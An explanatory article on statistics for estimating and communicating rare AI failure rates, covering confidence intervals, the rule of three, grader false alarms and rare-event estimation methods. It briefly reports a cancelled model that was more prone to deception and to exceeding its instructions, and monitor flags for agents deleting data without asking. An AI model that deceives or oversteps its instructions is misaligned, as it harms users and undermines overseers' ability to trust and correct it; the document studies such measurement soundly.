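# Communicating rare-failure rates of AI systems to executives and regulators

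## What is a rare-failure rate, and who decides on the strength of it?

A rare-failure rate is an estimate of how often an AI system does something seriously wrong, when such failures happen perhaps once in thousands or millions of uses. Developers estimate it from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The people who then decide whether to release, buy or permit the system have usually not run the tests, and often see one number in a summary. Two fields are relevant to presenting that number to them. Statistics covers what a finite test can establish about a very uncommon event, and research on risk communication, much of it medical, covers how a figure's wording or layout affects what people conclude from it. Most experiments in that research tested patients, students or online volunteers, and very few tested officials or managers.

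A failure that never appeared in testing can occur daily after release, because tests cover far fewer queries than public use does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in public use process billions of queries a day.

### Failures, opportunities and estimates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Before anyone can count either, someone has to decide what qualifies as a failure and what qualifies as an opportunity.

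When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also published a report on its tests of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For one test, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the final turn of each task in a simulated workspace. An automatic monitor then graded each result for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks. It gave the older model GPT-5.6 Sol 73, or 0.135%.

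OpenAI's rate counts flags raised by a monitor, and a flag can be wrong. So far, every flag at severity 4, the worst grade, has been either a false alarm or part of an artificial check of the monitor. The rate also depends heavily on which severity levels count as serious. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at severity 1 or 2, roughly 200 times the rate of serious flags. An executive who asks how often the model misbehaves could fairly be given either figure.

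The opportunity in this test was a task. Elsewhere it may be a request, a user, an attempted attack or a mile of driving, and readers can't tell which from a percentage alone. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, gives an example of the misunderstanding this can cause. A doctor tells patients that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will have one, but some patients think it means problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters. Trevena and colleagues consider a clearly defined denominator more important than the choice between percentages and counts when stating a single chance.

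Dividing 34 by 54,218 gives a point estimate, the single best value that the test supports. A different batch of 54,218 tasks would probably have produced a slightly different count, and a confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this chance variation. According to *What are confidence intervals?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the usual 95% level means that if someone sampled the same population many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the method, and it is a mistake to say that one particular published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. This mistake is common enough that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, covers it. An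 interval can also be one-sided, with only a lower bound or only an upper bound. For a failure rate, the upper bound is the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at the stated confidence level.

### One rate, written five ways

Take an invented assistant that fails seriously 3 times in 10,000 test requests and will handle 50 million requests a week. Its developer could report the result in any of these forms:

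| Form | Figure | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.03% | 3 ÷ 10,000 |
| Simple frequency | 3 in 10,000 | the count itself |
| 1-in-X format | about 1 in 3,333 | 10,000 ÷ 3 |
| Success rate | 99.97% | 100% − 0.03% |
| Expected failures | 15,000 a week | 0.0003 × 50,000,000 |

These are the same rate, provided that the test resembles real use. Anyone who knows the weekly volume can convert any row into any other, apart from the rounding in 3,333. An overseer here is an executive, board member, official or regulator who decides about an AI system without having run its tests. Whether an overseer would react the same way to 99.97% and to 15,000 a week is a separate, empirical question.

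None of the five forms states how much testing the rate is based on. Readers may take "3 in 10,000" to mean that 10,000 requests were tested, which is true here, but a developer who saw 300 failures in a million requests could report the same words with far better evidence. With only three failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to about 8.8 in 10,000.

### From a rate to a number of failures

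Two formulas carry a rate from the test to the world. The simpler one is

expected failures = rate × uses

and it produced the 15,000 in the table. "Expected" means the average over many such weeks. If failures strike independently of one another, most weeks will land within about 250 of that figure.

The other formula gives the chance of seeing any failure at all. If each use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. What remains is

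chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an office sends the assistant 1,000 requests. The chance that none of them results in a serious failure is 0.9997^1000, or about 74%, so the office has about a 26% chance of at least one. For the service as a whole, which handles 50 million requests a week, at least one serious failure a week is practically certain.

Developers use the same formula to work out what a test can detect. In the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) graded model replies to about 100,000 public conversations. They note that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% had a 95% chance of showing up at least once in a sample of that size. The test would miss such a failure the other 5% of the time.

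The formula assumes that failures are independent, but in AI systems they often aren't. One type of request may trigger the same fault every time, and attackers share the tricks that work, so failures come in clusters. The expected number of failures stays the same, but more offices get through their 1,000 requests without a failure than the formula predicts, and the unlucky ones get several at once.

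A failure that is very unlikely on any one request can still happen often if a system handles enough requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs whose probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and notes that large-scale use can turn such events into "eventual certainties". The invented assistant would produce a 1-in-100,000 failure about 500 times a week and a 1-in-a-billion failure every 20 weeks on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency in public use. A test of 10,000 requests, for example, would have about a 90% chance of showing neither of the assistant's two failures.

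### When the test does not resemble use

Both formulas apply the test rate to real traffic, which often causes problems because many safety tests are deliberately hard. OpenAI builds some of its benchmarks from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and the Astra system card warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Multiplying such a rate by 50 million would give an alarming but meaningless number.

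A test can also underestimate the real rate, even when it is built to imitate real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off at a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the misbehaviour in these replies to forecast its rate, then compared the forecast with the rate after release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", which Sheahan and Carroll describe as the model invoking search superficially, as if it were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and live environments, which better engineering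 might remove. They also concede that errors of this size limit how reliable the method is in its current form. If the invented assistant's rate were underestimated by the same factor, a forecast of 15,000 failures a week would mean more than 300,000 in practice.

Standard benchmarks have a version of the same problem. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which summarises a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and they need different calculations. Neither measures accuracy on the questions customers will ask, unless those questions are similar to the ones in the benchmark.

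### Simple frequencies and natural frequencies

"3 in 10,000" is a simple frequency, meaning one rate written as a count. Simple frequencies are often confused with natural frequencies because the names are similar. Natural frequencies are several linked counts from one population, and they show the base rate, which is how common the thing looked for is among everyone examined. They are used for a different task, working out what a positive test result or an alert means.

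Hoffrage and Koller (2015), in *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*, work through an example from breast screening. Of 1,000 women, 1%, or 10, have cancer. The scan detects 80% of cancers, so 8 of the 10 get a positive result. It also gives a false alarm to 10% of the 990 women without cancer, which adds 99 positive results. Of the 107 positive results, 8 are correct, or 7.5%.

The same steps work for an AI monitor. Suppose the invented assistant's developer adds one that catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, 300 fail seriously, and the monitor flags 270 of them. It also flags 9,997 of the other 999,700 requests. So of its 10,267 flags, 270 are serious failures, or under 3%. This is hard to see from the 90% and 1% rates alone, because they leave out how rare serious failures are.

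Trevena and colleagues' guide to presenting numbers distinguishes the two terms and works through a bowel cancer example in both natural frequencies and percentages. The frequency version starts with 30 people in 10,000 who have the disease. The percentage version misprints this as .003% instead of 0.3%, which is a hundred times too small. The same mistake could occur in a board paper.

Other authors use the term more loosely. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* describes natural frequencies as any pair of whole numbers in the form "a out of b", which would include "3 in 10,000". *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* separates the choice between writing "10 of 100" and "10%" from the choice of whether the counts preserve the structure of the population they came from. So evidence that linked counts help people interpret an alert does not show that "3 in 10,000"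 works better than "0.03%" for a single failure rate.

### Who decides, and what reaches them

A company's leadership decides whether to release a model. A hospital or police force decides whether to buy a system, a licensing authority decides whether it may operate, and a safety regulator decides whether to order a recall after something goes wrong. They need different quantities. For a release, the expected number of failures across all users matters most. The 26% is more useful to a buyer who will make 1,000 requests. A regulator considering a recall has to compare the number of failures that have occurred with the number implied by the developer's rate.

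Test results influence release decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task. Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. If governments decided instead, they would be further from the tests and would depend even more on how the results were written up.

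A figure typically goes through a log, a table, a summary and a briefing between the test and the decision. The Astra flags illustrate part of this path. The log holds 54,218 graded tasks. The detailed results give 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, with a percentage for each, but the text includes no confidence intervals. The overview at the front of the system card reports "roughly half as many" higher-severity flags as Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. It refers readers to the alignment section for the limitations, where OpenAI cautions that the results are more useful as a signal about internal use than as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

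The overview's phrase "roughly half as many" is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the counts had been 3,400 and 7,300, a serious-flag rate a hundred times as high. An executive briefed only from the overview learns that the new model did better than the old one, but can't estimate how many serious flags to expect across the tasks customers will give it, because the overview doesn't include a rate.

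## What can a test with few or no failures show?

Suppose the invented assistant had handled its 10,000 test requests with no serious failures. The point estimate of the failure rate would be zero, and a board paper might say that testing found no serious failures. An overseer needs to know how high the rate could be before the test would probably have caught a failure.

### The rule of three

At a failure rate of p, as before, n independent requests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a failure-free test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

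(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. At any higher rate, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

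If a test of 10,000 requests finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 15,000 serious failures a week at 50 million requests a week. Three failures in a test of the same size would give that same rate as the point estimate. So an overseer who hears that the test found no failures can't rule out the rate that another overseer would hear as "3 in 10,000".

Turned round, the rule gives the size of test needed to support a claim:

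| Rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Assistant's weekly failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 50 |

A single failure raises the number of tests required by more than half, because the numerator in the rule goes from 3.0 to 4.7. A rate of 1 in a billion requires 3 billion failure-free tests. For rates that low, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses methods other than direct counting.

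The numerator also depends on the confidence level. It is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%, so an upper bound means little without its confidence level. Software that prints a two-sided 95% interval will usually give an upper bound of about 3.7/n after a failure-free test, because it assigns half of the 5% error probability to the lower limit.

The rule assumes that the developer reports every run. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-request test with no failures. If a developer tests 14 versions that all have this rate, there is about a 51% chance that at least one passes. Reporting that version alone, with a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000, would be misleading even though the arithmetic is correct.

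### Three failures in 10,000

Three failures give a lower limit on the failure rate as well as an upper one. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, gets both from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent tests. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of three or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of three or more is 2.5%.

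For 3 failures in 10,000 requests, this gives the 95% interval quoted earlier, about 0.006% to 0.088%. In the assistant's weekly traffic, that is 3,100 to 43,800 serious failures. Reporting only the single figure of 15,000 omits this range, whose upper end is 14 times its lower end.

Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula, if they report a margin of error at all. The normal approximation assumes that the estimate varies around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve, and gives

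rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

Near zero this breaks down. A count of failures can't fall below zero but can easily come out several higher than expected, so its distribution is lopsided. For the assistant's three failures, the formula gives a range from −0.004% to 0.064%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit implies 32,000 failures a week instead of 43,800. With no failures the result is worse, since the expression under the square root is zero and the formula gives 0% ± 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval shrinks to nothing in exactly this way when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

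Bowyer and colleagues also simulated many small evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They consider the normal approximation adequate once a benchmark has thousands of questions. That advice suits scores well away from 0% and 100%, but when failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of questions. This is why the formula gave an impossible limit even with 10,000 requests. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, uses the normal approximation only where more than 30 failures are expected.

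Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is a corrected version of the normal approximation. For three failures in 10,000, Wilson's method gives 0.010% to 0.088% and the simplest Bayesian method gives 0.011% to 0.088%. All three methods have nearly the same upper limit, so an overseer worried about how high the failure rate could be has little reason to care which one the developer picked.

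More failures narrow the range considerably. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. If those flags were independent, the exact interval runs from about 0.043% to 0.088%, so its upper end is only about twice its lower end.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The standard isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, and that counts only one of the many systems on board.

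Testing software for long enough to prove that it meets such a standard is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed, so waiting for one failure on one copy would take more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

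Even if a developer fixes each fault as it appears and extrapolates the improvement, showing that a program is reliable enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the aviation standard only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

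These calculations assume that testing runs no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in testing. If a system gets one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Language models partly fit this exception, since a developer can run many copies at once and put three million requests through them in far less time than a person would need to send them. But someone also has to check each answer, which Butler and Finelli note often takes much longer than running the program.

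Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating even that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

### How many miles is enough?

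Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars, treating each mile as an opportunity to fail. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to support three kinds of claim about each of these rates.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
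|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be lower, if it is truly 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Every row uses 95% confidence, and the bottom row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The 275 million miles come from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would also require about 96 deaths, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed.

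A lower confidence level requires fewer test miles. Kalra and Paddock mention that car makers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. At that level, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when they wrote. Kalra and Paddock doubt that test driving alone can establish safety before release, and recommend combining it with simulation, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

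Fleets have since driven much further. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, put its total at 270 million autonomous miles in September. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, or 841 fewer. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a difference this large with counts in the hundreds.

The counts are small again for more severe crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the figure of 58 is right, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement, and the evidence for it didn't exist in 2016.

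Much less has changed for deaths. At the 2013 human rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of producing none. Those miles are also only 3% of the 8.8 billion needed to measure the death rate to within 20%.

Dividing the mileage by city or type of crash makes the samples small again. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, a US road-safety institute that insurers fund, reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall and 76% below in Phoenix, but 4% above in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. An official in Austin who saw only the local figure might conclude that the cars were no safer than human drivers, but the local sample can't settle the question.

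### Starting from a prior belief

Many overseers would like to know the probability that the true failure rate is below some target. Bayesian statistics gives this probability, while a confidence interval doesn't. The analyst first writes down a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the probability of the test result at each rate, and rescales the products to add up to 100%. This gives an updated distribution called the posterior.

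The simplest prior treats every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. If the assistant then gets through 10,000 requests without a failure, the posterior probability that its true rate exceeds x is

(1 − x)^10,001

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x ≈ 3/10,001, which is almost exactly the rule of three, but the interpretation is more direct. Given this prior, the assistant's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.03% and about a 63% probability of being below 0.01%.

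But the bound depends heavily on the prior. Under the flat prior, a 90% failure rate is as plausible as a tiny one, which few people would believe of a system that already works. A developer might argue that earlier models were very reliable and choose a prior equivalent to having already seen about 100,000 failure-free requests. The 95% bound would then be about 1,500 failures a week before the test starts, and about 1,360 after 10,000 failure-free test requests. With the flat prior, the same data give a bound of 15,000. The lower figure comes almost entirely from the developer's assumptions, not from the test.

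Littlewood and Strigini make this objection with the example of an observer who has run a program for only 1,000 hours without failure. The observer wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. They found a prior that leads to this conclusion, but it requires the observer to believe before any testing that the chance is already about 46%, which the test then raises to 50%. An observer who treats every failure rate as equally plausible could conclude from the same test only that the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. That observer would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for another billion.

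Littlewood and Strigini still prefer the Bayesian method, partly because it makes the observer's starting belief explicit, but they insist that a strong prior needs scientific support. A record of earlier successes provides only limited support. If n earlier products all met the required standard, and the analyst began with no opinion about the developer's methods, the expected chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful models out of eight would justify only 90% confidence in the ninth. Even this assumes that the ninth resembles the other eight in every way that matters, and they knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity in software.

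### Test items that resemble one another

The calculations so far treat test requests as independent. But developers often write a few hundred scenarios and produce many variants of each, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. The variants therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent requests would.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores across repeated draws was about 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, the usual 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but contained the true score only about half the time.

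A standard correction from survey research multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives a rough equivalent number of independent tests.

Suppose the assistant's 10,000 requests were 500 scenarios with 20 variants each. If the variants of a scenario always passed or failed together, the developer would have only 500 independent tests. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.6%, or 300,000 failures a week. If the correlation between variants (ρ) were 0.5, the requests would be equivalent to about 950 independent tests, and the bound would be close to 160,000 failures a week. An overseer who treated all 10,000 requests as independent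 would calculate a bound of 15,000, less than a tenth of either figure.

The right value of ρ varies widely. Qiu found about 0.74 for variants of one mathematics template but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every item has the same result, and so has to take it from earlier tests. When Qiu did this for ordinary benchmark scores from a single attempt per problem, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

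### Use that differs from the test

A confidence interval covers only the kinds of requests that the developer sampled. Suppose 1% of the assistant's real traffic is in a language that the test left out, and the assistant fails on 5% of those requests. Those requests alone would produce 25,000 serious failures a week. A test of ten million requests in the other languages could still produce no serious failures, which would give a 95% upper bound of 15 a week.

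Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert results from one environment to another. The same is true of the driving figures. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so even a precise crash rate there wouldn't establish the rate on a rural road in snow.

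The system, like its surroundings, can change after the test. If a developer fixes a fault, the interval still describes the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures. Updating a language model raises the same problem. The earlier test results apply to the new version only as far as someone can show that it behaves like the old one.

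### Errors by the grader

Large tests usually rely on an automatic grader, often another AI model, to decide which outputs are failures. When real failures are rare, most of the outputs it flags can be false alarms, as with the invented assistant's monitor. A developer who counts every flag as a failure would then report a failure rate that is far too high.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 outputs, and its grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs. In a million outputs, the grader flags all 100 real failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. The developer counts about 1,100 failures and reports a rate of 0.11%, 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

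The confidence interval adds to the problem because it looks precise. For 1,100 flags in a million, it runs from about 0.10% to 0.12%, far above the true rate. A larger test would only narrow it around the wrong number. The false alarms also hide improvement. If the developer halved the true failure rate, the count would drop from 1,100 to 1,050, and an overseer would see a fall of under 5%.

Subtracting the false alarms is possible in principle. With this grader,

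true rate ≈ (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false-alarm rate)

which gives (0.11% − 0.10%) / (100% − 0.10%), or about 0.01%. But the answer depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very accurately. If the developer believes it is 0.09%, the estimate doubles to 0.02%. If the developer believes it is 0.11%, the estimate is zero. Even measuring the false-alarm rate to within 10% would mean checking about 384,000 harmless outputs by hand.

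Missed failures, by contrast, make the failure rate look lower than it is. If a grader catches only half of the real failures and raises no false alarms, a test with no flags in 10,000 outputs puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 3. For the assistant, that means up to 30,000 failures a week. Making the grader more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. OpenAI faced this trade-off when estimating how often users show signs of a mental health crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the relevant conversations, and compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

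The practical solution is often to have people review every flag. In the million-output example, reviewers would read 1,100 outputs to find the 100 real failures, which is far less work than checking 384,000. They would still miss any failure the grader hadn't flagged, and they may disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI had mental health clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

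## Can a failure too rare to observe be estimated?

It can, but only with assumptions that the test can't fully check. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 requests can report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 and little else. To estimate a rate of 1 in a million from a test that small, the developer can either make failures more common during the test and correct for that, or measure how close the system came to failing and extrapolate. Researchers have tried both methods on language models since 2024, mostly in cases where they could also work out the true rate and check the estimates against it.

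### Sampling risky requests more heavily

Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to the hypothetical assistant is about one risky topic. The assistant fails on 2% of those requests and on no others, so its overall failure rate is 2 in a million. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests would include about one on the risky topic and have about a 2% chance of showing a failure.

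The developer instead takes half of the 10,000 test requests from the risky topic, and 100 of those 5,000 fail. Risky requests make up 50% of the test but 0.01% of real use, so they are 5,000 times more common in the test. Each failure therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The 100 failures count as 0.02 of a failure in total, and dividing that by the 10,000 requests gives the correct failure rate of 2 in a million. Seeing 100 failures in ordinary testing would take about 50 million requests.

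The general formula is

estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures x

where n is the number of test cases, p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test.

If every case that can fail has some chance of appearing in the test, the average of this estimate over many repeated tests equals the true rate, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. Suppose the developer overlooked very long conversations, which make up 1 in 1,000 real requests, and the assistant also fails on 1% of them. This raises the true rate from 2 to 12 in a million. The ordinary half of the test contains about five long conversations, and there is a 95% chance that none of them fails. The developer then reports 2 in a million, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.4, which is one-sixth of the true rate.

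In the other 5% of tests, a long conversation fails. Its weight is about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a risky-topic failure, so the estimate rises to about 202 in a million. The average over many tests is still 12 in a million, but almost no single test produces an estimate close to that.

### The first tests on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods against known rates. Wu and Hilton ran three small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs each to measure how often particular tokens (words or parts of words) were the model's top prediction. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Ordinary testing with that many runs would almost always find nothing. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates.

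Wu and Hilton also tried methods that work without finding a single failure. One takes the model's internal state just before it produces an output, splits it into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which produce the rare token. Its weakness is that it treats the two parts as independent. It did worse than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces one chosen code is practically impossible, but the chance of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

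The inputs in these experiments were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the "failures" were single tokens that a developer could filter out. Real failures usually develop over a whole answer or a series of actions.

### Breaking a rare failure into stages

Splitting methods replace one very unlikely event with several moderately unlikely ones:

P(failure) = P(reaching stage 1) × P(reaching stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

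Multiplying six probabilities of 1 in 10 gives 1 in a million. A tester can start with 1,000 cases, keep the 100 or so that get furthest toward failure, copy them back up to 1,000 with some random variation, and repeat. With six rounds of 1,000 cases, the tester can estimate a failure rate that would otherwise take several million ordinary cases to measure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a model's internal states. This avoids a search through text, but the method relies on a fitted distribution of normal internal states and may reach states that no input can produce. When the tail of the fitted distribution had the wrong shape, the method sometimes greatly underestimated the event's probability.

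*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates by copying some answers and dropping others while the model is still writing them. Suppose a model has started 100 answers, each carrying 1% of the probability, and ten look as if they might fail. The method copies those ten until there are 50 and thins the other 90 to 50. Each of the first 50 now carries 0.2%, and each of the others 1.8%. The model continues all 100 and the process repeats. The estimated failure rate is the total probability carried by the answers that failed.

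Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the method sorts the answers, but sorting them badly makes individual runs useless. When they sorted the answers at random, about 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero.

The main test used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 12.4 times in a million. That rate comes from about a million outputs, so it rests on roughly 13 failures and is itself imprecise. The closest version of the method averaged 12.5 in a million over repeated runs of 14,336 outputs each, but the standard deviation between runs was 20.7 in a million. A developer who ran it once could easily have reported a rate several times too low. The method was also estimated to be only about twice as efficient as ordinary testing. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average estimates were within 14% to 26% of the direct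 counts, but those failures were far more common, at 0.25% to 3.8% of answers.

Weighted ensemble sampling has an advantage when someone later widens the definition of a failure. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing outputs to estimate the new failure rate. The true rate was 2.9 in 10,000. Versions of their method gave estimates of 2.9 to 3.3 in 10,000, while two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of failure gave estimates of 1.1 and 1.2.

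### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extrapolation can be used even when the test produces no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a small test to predict how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set of requests.

The method gives every test request a probability of failure instead of a pass or a fail. A developer can get this probability by having the model answer the request many times, or by using the probabilities it assigns to particular words. A request that looks safe may still fail once in 100,000 attempts. The developer then looks at how quickly these probabilities rise towards the riskiest requests.

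Suppose that, of 1,000 test requests, the tenth-riskiest fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the riskiest with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a fifth, from 5 to 4, between the 1-in-100 request and the 1-in-1,000 request. The forecast assumes that it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in requests, to 3.2 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, 2.56 for 100,000 and 2.05 for a million. The riskiest of a million requests would then fail about once in 110 attempts.

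The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line. But with only ten points, a change in one can shift the forecast. If the riskiest request in the example had failed once in 16,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for a million requests would drop to about once in 310.

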